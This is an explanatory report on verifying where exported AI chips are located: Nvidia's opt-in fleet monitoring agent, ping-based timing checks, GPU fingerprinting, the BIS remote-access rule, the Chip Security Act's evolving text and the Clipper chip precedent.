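The service is more informative when nobody is trying to deceive Nvidia. Suppose a company in Dubai buys second-hand servers without knowing that they were meant to stay in Singapore, and enrols them. Nvidia could match the serial numbers against its sales records and see that the chips had moved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia could not switch off chips that turn up in China but could probably trace them back through the supply chain.

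### Nvidia's three assurances

Nvidia describes the service as read-only, open source and optional.

Nvidia calls the agent read-only, meaning that it changes nothing on the server and that Nvidia's own servers cannot write data back to the chip. The company told Reuters that no feature of its GPUs lets Nvidia "or a remote actor" disable them. This goes further than its denial in August 2025, when it objected to shutdown functions that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Neither statement covers firmware that Nvidia might sign later. An administrator installs the agent with full privileges, so a future version could do much more than read, but the customer would have to install that version and could inspect the code first.

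Customers can use the agent's open-source code to check what data it sends out. They can also build the agent from that code and run it offline, so it writes its readings to a local file, or connect it to their own monitoring system without joining Nvidia's service. This gives them much of the health monitoring without sending Nvidia anything, but they lose the dashboard and the integrity check.

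However, some of the software beneath the agent is closed. The installation instructions require an Nvidia package, "datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary", which supplies many of the agent's readings, and the chip's firmware is closed too. This gap is modest, because an owner can still compare what the agent sends with what its code is supposed to send.

The larger gap in what customers can check is at Nvidia's end. Nvidia describes the platform as "fully auditable", according to TechSpot, but it has published only the agent's code. That code cannot show who at Nvidia may search the records, whether Nvidia combines them with its sales data, or whether it really deletes them after 365 days. Customers would need an outside audit of Nvidia's cloud to check any of this, and the audit would describe the system only on the day of the inspection.

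The promise that the service is optional is the easiest to verify. If the customer never installs the agent, the service receives nothing from it. A customer who has installed it can run one command to erase the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to, and another to uninstall it. Nvidia keeps the records it already has until the retention period ends. It can see when the server last reported, but not whether the owner has sold it, unplugged it or left the service.

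The service is a poor defence against smuggling, as TechSpot also concluded, because customers choose whether to install it and smugglers have good reason not to.

### Turning an optional tool into a condition of sale

Nvidia could require buyers to install the agent as part of the sales contract, and BIS could attach the same requirement to an export licence. Congress could go further than either by passing the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require chip makers to include location verification technology before they export.

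Fleet Intelligence already has a feature that would suit such a rule. Customers can download their inventory as a file digitally signed by Nvidia, and anyone can check the signature with free software. Nvidia recommends these signed reports for "regulatory compliance, audits, and supply-chain verification". A licence could require the buyer to send one to BIS every month.

A valid signature proves that the file came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the locations are correct or the list is complete. If a buyer of 1,000 chips enrolled 900 and sold the other 100, Nvidia would sign a genuine report on the 900. The regulator would have to compare the report with Nvidia's sales records to notice the shortfall, then find out whether the missing chips were in Shenzhen, in storage or waiting for repair.

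Attestation would partly help, because each chip has its own secret key, so the buyer could not fake daily reports from chips it no longer had. But the buyer could still arrange for the new owner to keep the chips enrolled through a proxy. A compulsory version of the service would therefore catch careless buyers and make diversion more expensive, but it would need a better location check to stop a determined smuggler. Attestation would not be available for the H200s now going to China.

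Nvidia's monitoring agent is currently neither hidden nor compulsory, so it is not a backdoor. If owners had to run it for as long as they used the chips, they would know about it but could no longer refuse it. China's regulator would then have a stronger case than it had against the H20, although the agent would still only observe.

### Who could command the data

Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia observe a server for as long as it stays enrolled. The published design gives Nvidia no way to use the service to change a server, disable it or read the customer's files. This is clearly ongoing access, though it is mild and the owner can end it.

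Nvidia controls the records once it receives them, and the US government could probably obtain them under the CLOUD Act, although Nvidia could dispute whether the Act covers a monitoring service. The obvious reason to demand them would be a criminal investigation into smuggled chips. Nvidia keeps the records for a year by default, so prosecutors could look back that far.

The government may not need to compel anyone if Nvidia chooses to share the records. Customers who installed the agent to find overheating chips may not expect Nvidia to share their data with the government.

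Nvidia could comply with an order to search records it already holds without changing anything on the customer's side. An order to collect more than the agent now reads would be harder to carry out secretly, because Nvidia would have to release a new version and wait for customers to install it, and any customer could compare the new code with the old.

There is no publicly known case of Nvidia or a government using the service against an owner's wishes. That is limited reassurance, because the service has been generally available for only seven months and customers could not tell if someone copied their records from Nvidia's cloud.

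## Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server at a known place to work out the farthest away the chip could be. Engineers call the timed message a ping and the server a landmark. A smuggler can easily fool checks based on internet addresses by sending the traffic through a rented server in a permitted country. The same detour delays a timed reply, so it cannot make a distant chip look close.

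American officials and researchers want such a check because many chips go missing after export, though nobody knows how many. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, within a range from tens of thousands to one million. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that researchers base a minimum on the more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and press investigations have exposed, then use statistical models to estimate undetected smuggling.

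Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

In a typical scheme, a distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia receives legally exported chips, relabels them and ships them to China. Erich Grunewald, who studies the trade, described this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the same kind of transshipment, along with purchases by universities.

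### From a timed reply to a distance limit

The check combines a clock with the signing ability that chips already use for attestation.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Software on the host computer carries both messages, because the chip has no internet connection of its own.
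3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives and verifies the signature. A valid signature on the fresh number shows that this particular chip has just answered.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The formula for the last step is:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 km of distance through fibre, or 150 km at the full speed of light.

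Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore times the chip's replies. A reply in 2 ms means the chip is within 200 km of the landmark if the signal went through fibre, and within 300 km whatever the signal went through, so the chip cannot be in China. If a smuggler has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the signal has to travel 5,200 km there and back, which takes at least 26 ms through fibre and 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. A real reply would take longer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. But radio links and some special fibres are faster than ordinary glass, so a cautious operator would rely on the 17 ms figure, which no technology can beat.

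The operator might accept any reply that arrives within 10 ms. Even at the speed of light, a signal can travel at most 1,500 km and back in that time, which is not far enough to reach mainland China from Singapore. The limit still allows the chip in Johor several milliseconds for network congestion and for computing its signature.

The landmark measures only the total delay, which includes both the chip's signing time and the signal's travel time. If the operator counts all of it as travel, the distance limit is safe but may be too loose to be useful. A signature that took 100 ms would stretch the limit to 10,000 km through fibre. If the operator subtracts an expected signing time, a smuggler who finds a way to make the chip sign faster can move it further away without failing the check. The check therefore works best with a signature that is quick and always takes the same time.

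Using several landmarks narrows the area because the chip must be within every landmark's distance limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that estimates the chip's most probable location from each landmark's past measurements. This can be more precise when everyone is honest, since real delays depend heavily on routing and congestion. However, a smuggler could distort the estimate by adding delay, while a distance limit would only become looser and would still be correct.

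A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor behind a congested connection. The check is therefore much better at clearing chips of suspicion than at showing that one has gone to China. Near a border, even a fast reply can be ambiguous. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there that accepted replies within 2 ms could not rule out a chip just across the border. The operator would need a shorter time limit or another landmark further south.

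### What the reply reveals about the owner

The landmark receives a signature and measures a delay, neither of which contains the customer's data or describes the workload. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing, and "not even where exactly the chip is". Burga is right about the workload, but the location can be more precise than he suggests. Measurements are usually very rough but can become precise if a landmark is very close to the chip, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that can prove they follow agreed rules.

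A foreign government would learn little from a single timing check. But if every exported chip had to reply to regular checks, whoever kept the results would have a record of which chips were running, roughly where they were, and when each one stopped replying. An intelligence agency would value such a record of another country's computing power, even if it contained no customer data.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a different design that could reveal less. The chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its own location, and signs only a statement that it is in a permitted area. The owner discloses almost nothing, but the regulator has to trust the chip to measure and report accurately, which requires stronger protection against tampering.

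Setting up the check requires more access than running it. AI Frontiers reports that current chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Nvidia would have to sign the update with its own key, and the owner would have to trust that it contained nothing beyond the location check. A data centre that keeps its servers off the internet would also have to open a network path for the challenges.

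The scheme determines who would command the check. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that chip makers run the landmarks and that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check. Owners would then know when someone was checking their chips. They could refuse, but BIS could treat the refusal as grounds for investigation. Nobody has yet used the method to enforce export controls, so there is no record of use or abuse.

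### What tests have shown

Developers have built a basic version of this check for Nvidia's H100, using landmark servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, according to Transformer. This suggests that a working system would not need specially built data centres. The prototype shows little more than that existing chips can take part in such a check. The published descriptions do not include its accuracy or how well it resisted cheating.

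Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide better measurements of the timing itself in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They tried to locate GPUs rented from cloud providers, without using Nvidia's keys. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. Of the 169 devices that responded, one reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong, so they discarded its result. Measurements from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which put the chip at most 79 km from that device.

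Accuracy fell where fewer landmarks were nearby. An older V100 chip was located to within 270 km of its declared site, and timing from the nearest usable device showed it was no more than 298 km away. In a looser test of a server in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay measured delays to 30 fixed reference points, and the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km. The test ruled out nine distant cities, from New York to Sydney, but wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. An error of 270 km would not matter for export controls in Johor but could matter a great deal near the Chinese border.

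The providers in these tests were not trying to hide anything. A dishonest owner could refuse to answer, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. The owner could also copy a chip's secret key into a decoy, which would reply promptly from Johor while the real chip ran in Shenzhen.

One possible defence is to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead of its key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wrote a program that makes a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, so that order differs from chip to chip. The verifier also supplies a number called a seed, which changes the conditions of the race so that a decoy cannot replay an old result. Before sale, the maker would record each chip's results for many seeds. The verifier would later have the chip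 run the program again with one of those seeds.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 chips, running it ten times per chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the recorded fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. The test was demanding because all the chips were the same model. Alpay and Alpay's fingerprint perfectly separated two chips of different models, which is an easier task.

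These results are promising, but 24 chips is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5%. If the true figure were that low, checking 100,000 chips once would produce about 1,500 mismatches, almost certainly more than BIS could investigate. Tee and Happel also did not test whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts or changes in temperature.

The fingerprint test checked only identity, and adding a location check would be difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 ms, which is longer than a signal takes to travel through fibre from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. Tee and Happel recognise this problem in general terms. They would need a much faster fingerprint, or a way to prove that a quick timed reply and a slower fingerprint came from the same chip.

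### Costs and comparison with other methods

The servers and software would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They take these figures from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald works. The range covers 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. The estimates leave out the cost of investigating suspicious results, which could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

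In a broader comparison published by CSET in October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five categories of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools and automatic geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timed replies. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. All the others were too insecure, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning, for example, can be fooled by false signals, and real signals often do not reach inside a data centre.

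The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one particular choice of numbers. But nobody has operated such a system against real smugglers, and any mistake in how the model represents them would affect every scenario. Feldgoise also said that the ping-based method has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness". CSET recommends combining it with a small number of physical inspections.

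Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the servers, but smugglers have allegedly found a way to cheat these inspections too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, who discuss the indictment, the scheme involved filling a facility with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

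Dummy servers would not have deceived a ping-based check, because an empty box cannot sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check whether equipment works, and note that a signed reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than its serial number. An inspector might notice a decoy that answers with copied keys, because it would probably not look or perform like a hall full of AI servers. The two methods have different weaknesses, so they work better together.

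Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS has records of export applications and shipments, but its ordinary rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. Only certain approved data centres must keep them, and they report twice a year. As a warning, Avellar and Grunewald cite the nuclear inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s, who concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

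Experts disagree about the methods in between. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would be hard to do from Shenzhen. CSET considers inspections by mail too insecure, probably because an owner could send a different chip with a swapped serial number, a risk Avellar and Grunewald themselves mention. The swap would be much harder if the embassy powered up the chip and checked its signature, but that would require suitable equipment and trained staff. A newer problem for video inspections is that AI can now generate false live footage of a data centre.

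An inspection is more intrusive for the owner than a timed reply, since strangers walk around the server room and examine the equipment. But the visit ends, and foreign inspectors generally need the host country's permission to come. A ping-based check requires much less from the owner each time, but it continues for as long as the chip has to reply, so it gives a foreign government more ongoing access than an occasional inspection.

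### How smugglers could avoid the check

The check works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot track chips through ports and warehouses. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that chip companies used to send employees to follow shipments and account for every sealed crate, but that this was expensive and open to abuse. The hidden trackers that American agents put in selected shipments make it possible to follow some chips in transit.

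A register of exported chips could make this gap useful to investigators. If BIS knew which chips should have arrived in Johor by March, it could investigate those that had not replied by June. It would learn of the diversion months late, when the chips might already be in use in China, but it would know which exporter and distributor had handled them. Without such a register, nobody would notice that a chip was missing.

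Smugglers could also keep a chip offline after installing it. Training an AI model does not require an internet connection, and a buyer of smuggled hardware has little reason to respond to an American server. However, a chip may also fail to reply for innocent reasons, such as being in storage, under repair or on an isolated network. Hardware failures probably account for few cases. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

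Copying keys is harder than staying offline. Extracting a key from a chip would take highly specialised tools, according to AI Frontiers. But Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone with the chip in a laboratory. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might be worthwhile for a government but would be slow for a dealer with thousands to sell. A software flaw that exposed many keys at once would be far more damaging.

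Smugglers can manipulate the timing in two ways, but both have limits. They can delay a reply, but this makes the result too vague to clear the chip. An unusually large range of possible locations could also make regulators suspicious, as AI Frontiers points out. Smugglers can also use a faster network route to make a chip seem closer than it would over the ordinary internet, although they cannot get below 17 ms from Shenzhen. A strict cut-off protects against this if the operator has a landmark in Singapore, but not if the nearest landmark is 2,000 km away.

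The landmarks also need protection, because an intruder who took control of one could make it report any delay. The misplaced device in Alpay and Alpay's test produced the same kind of error by accident, and they caught it because its measurements conflicted with those from many other devices. A sparse network would not offer the same protection.

### Chips that never leave a permitted country

Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply equally quickly in either case. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure. That argument is less convincing given that a few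 hundred servers may be enough, but the objection about rental applies regardless of cost.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has addressed this problem with a separate rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain one.

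The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a BIS measure of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, but a Chinese customer may be able to stay below the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

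The rule supports the critics' argument that knowing a chip's location is not enough. Enforcing it depends on suppliers and data centres checking who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could also examine how much computing power a cloud provider gives each customer. They rate such audits as more invasive than timed replies, and the auditors would indeed see who was using the chips and how heavily. Washington may therefore need more information from foreign data centres to control rental than to control smuggling.

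A rented chip in Malaysia is easier to control than a smuggled one in Shenzhen because the operator can end the rental contract, and a government with influence over the operator can press it to do so. There is no comparable option once a Chinese company owns the chip and has it in China.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reporting takes place. A supplier would now probably need a licence to sell new H100s to a Brazilian university. BIS could in principle make regular location checks a condition of that licence, even if Congress never passes the US Chip Security Act.

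### How useful an imperfect check would be

Supporters of ping-based checks do not expect them to stop all smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. Feldgoise expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs and give investigators leads, but admits that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

The argument that location checks would give BIS better leads is stronger. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that BIS "has no idea" which chips to investigate first once they have gone overseas. Location checks would separate chips that have very probably stayed where they should from those that need a closer look. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and 9,200 answer promptly from the right area. Ordinary hardware failures over a year would explain about 45 of the other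 800. BIS would have good reason to ask about the rest and could send inspectors to one building instead of choosing among hundreds.

Timing checks work best against dealers who divert part of a shipment and hope that nobody counts. They work less well against a government willing to attack individual chips in a laboratory, and not at all against rental that looks legal. There appear to be many such dealers. Grunewald's description of the trade includes both small and big sellers, and many of them would find it hard to keep hundreds of decoys answering for years.

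The benefits also depend on BIS following up on the leads. AI Frontiers describes the agency as badly underfunded. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give it $450 million for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. If investigators cannot visit the buildings where chips have stopped replying, smugglers will soon learn that they can ignore the check. Chips that slow down or stop when they fail to prove their location would depend less on investigators, but they would give the seller's government far more power over an honest owner than a timed reply does.

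## The US Chip Security Act and the arguments for and against it

The Chip Security Act would allow exports of American AI chips only if someone can check that they have not been smuggled to China. The first version, from May 2025, required location verification on every advanced chip within 180 days. Congress has since given the Commerce Department more time, allowed inspections and company statements in place of electronic checks, and added a clause about kill switches. Most of the objections apply more to the first version than to the later ones, but the Act's wording still gives some support to the fear that location checks will lead to remote shutdown.

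### From a short bill to the defence bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, as the lead sponsors. Huizenga's co-lead is Bill Foster, a Democrat whose remarks about chip tracking probably prompted part of China's accusation against Nvidia.

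The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Members of both parties supported it. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

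The sponsors then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment in late June. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by mid-July the Senate's package of amendments was due to include it, along with two other bills on chip exports. Beijing promptly denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, gave his consent on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

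The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the bill includes the Chip Security Act. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The president would also have to sign it. Negotiators could change the wording of earlier versions, so the final law may omit provisions of the March or June text.

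### What the Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it, covered chips and computers in four export-control categories that BIS defines largely by computing performance. These could have included some powerful gaming graphics cards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June, covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It does not direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs, although Commerce may still require information from them.

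Both texts apply when a product leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or passes to a new user within a foreign country. The Brazilian university's existing server would therefore need no check until the university sold it, at which point the buyer might need one. The June text exempts chips in the United States.

The biggest change between the versions is in what satisfies the requirement. The May 2025 bill required each chip to be "outfitted with" a mechanism that verifies its location. The later versions require only that someone "secure" the chip with a mechanism that can show whether it has illegally gone to a country of concern, mainly countries under a US arms embargo. Four kinds of mechanism qualify in the June text:

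- periodic audits or stock counts at the customer's site;
- periodic written assurances that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce trusts;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The written assurances, which the bill calls "attestations", are statements by a company and are unrelated to a chip's signed reports about its firmware. To give an attestation, an American company or its subsidiary has to keep continuous control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of.

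The Commerce Department chooses among the mechanisms and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Sweden might only have to sign a statement twice a year, while a Malaysian reseller's customers might have to answer pings. Written statements give the US government no technical channel to the chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text and shows how far its deadlines had slipped. The June text loosened some duties further.

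| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on each chip within 180 days | A mechanism that can reveal diversion within one year, as far as practicable | The same deadline, but only as far as Commerce's own study recommends |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule must require a report when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | The final rule may require such reports |
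| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Latest date for the first of these | Three years after enactment | Four years after enactment | Four years after enactment |

Under the May 2025 bill, an exporter had to report a chip only if it obtained "credible information" that the chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user, or had been tampered with. In March this changed to require a report if the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* gone to a country of concern. A chip in storage or behind a congested connection could therefore be reported to Washington, though its owner would first get a reasonable time to find it or repair the check. This rule is far better for catching smugglers, who seldom leave credible information behind, but it also means many more reports about innocent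 customers. The June text leaves the choice of rule to the Commerce Department.

If the president signs the June version in December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by July 2027 and propose regulations by September. The first requirements would take effect by December 2027.

### Who would hold the location data

None of the versions specifies who would run the landmark servers or store their results. Chip makers are the most likely candidates, because they hold the records needed to verify a chip's signature, and Avellar and Grunewald propose having them run the servers. Auditors' reports and written assurances would start with the customer or its cloud provider. In each case, Commerce would normally depend on a private company to pass on the information.

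Commerce could receive that information through the failure reports, if it requires them. It could also build its own register, as all the versions let it record the location and "current end-user" of every covered chip sold abroad. They also let it check the ownership and location of any chip however it considers appropriate. Under the May 2025 bill, only companies with an export licence or other authorisation had to supply information for the register. The June text extends this duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips.

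The register is optional, and its effect on foreign customers depends mostly on how Commerce uses the option. If the department asks only about failed checks, it will learn about a small share of chips. A required monthly list would show it where AI hardware is located outside the United States and China, and who uses it. Chip makers already have much of this information, but in separate sales records that go out of date.

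The June text applies the confidentiality rules of existing export-control law to the records. Those rules keep the records from the public, which protects a customer from its competitors but not from American agencies. The text sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the register. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. It would be useful for that purpose, but it would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

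### What its supporters expect from it

Supporters mainly cite smuggling cases. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill, said that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence "that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites an alleged scheme with dummy servers, in which the defendants used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. On 25 March, the day before the committee met, prosecutors announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plan to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China.

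These cases show that serial numbers and paperwork are easy to fake. They are weaker evidence that this Act would have stopped the smugglers, because an audit would satisfy the Act, and the smugglers used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

The second argument is that location checks could benefit buyers. The May 2025 bill expressed the hope that better checks would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil, where BIS has required licences for advanced chips since November, might reasonably accept a location check in return for faster approval. But the Act does not guarantee faster approval. It calls for Commerce to recommend where controls could be relaxed, but the department can add the checks and still keep the licences.

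### New weaknesses in the chips

Security specialists worry that any function added to a chip for the government will also give attackers something to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this objection to the 2025 bill. The sponsors evidently took the risk seriously, because every version requires Commerce to analyse whether later mechanisms could introduce vulnerabilities.

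The risk depends on the mechanism. Audits and written assurances add no code to the chip. A ping-based check adds a program on the host computer, new firmware and a network path to the landmark. Each could contain a flaw, and a firmware flaw would be the worst because firmware controls the whole chip. The landmark only needs to request a signature from the chip. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify a location, but could not read a customer's data unless the software that answers those requests also had a flaw.

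The Act offers some protection, although the wording has weakened. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* includes a rule of interpretation stating that the bill does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026, the wording had changed to "meaningfully undermine". The added word suggests that the drafters expected some loss of security and meant to accept a small one.

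The debate usually gives too little attention to the register. An adversary who stole it would learn where American-designed AI chips are located across dozens of countries, and no update could undo that. A flaw in a location check would expose the machines that run it, but the maker could fix the flaw with an update.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example in arguing against built-in government access is the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency designed the chip for encrypted telephones, and the White House announced it in April 1993. Officials wanted companies and citizens to have strong encryption, but they also wanted to still be able to tap calls. They chose key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a device's secret key and releases it only with proper authority.

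Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. When technicians programmed the chip, they split this key into two parts, each useless without the other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept one part and a Treasury office kept the other. For every call, the two telephones set up a new 80-bit key and used it to encrypt the conversation with a secret algorithm called Skipjack.

Before the conversation began, the chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's 32-bit identification number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's permanent key. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" shared by all Clipper chips. An investigator who had recorded a call could decrypt the block with the family key and read the identification number. With a warrant, the investigator could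 then obtain both parts of the chip's permanent key, combine them, recover the key for the call and listen to the conversation.

Users could have escaped this by leaving the block out, so the designers made the receiving chip decrypt a call only if the block arrived with a valid checksum.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the weakness in that defence and published it in 1994 in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes the test. A user could generate random blocks, test them on their own chip until one passed, and send that one in place of the real block. The receiving chip would accept it, but an investigator who opened it would find nonsense. The search took about 40 minutes on average on the prototype card Blaze tested, which was too slow for a phone call but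 fast enough for email or stored files.

The flaw Blaze found let a user keep the government's strong encryption while blocking the government's access. It did not let criminals listen to anyone, so it is a poor example of Nvidia's main point, that built-in access endangers honest customers. The escrowed keys are a better example, because anyone who obtained both parts of a chip's key could decrypt every recorded call made with it.

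Few people bought Clipper. Its use was voluntary, and the government was the main customer for the best-known product that contained it, an AT&T telephone attachment. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a secure telephone when the US government held the keys, and Americans could get encryption without escrow, some of it free. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

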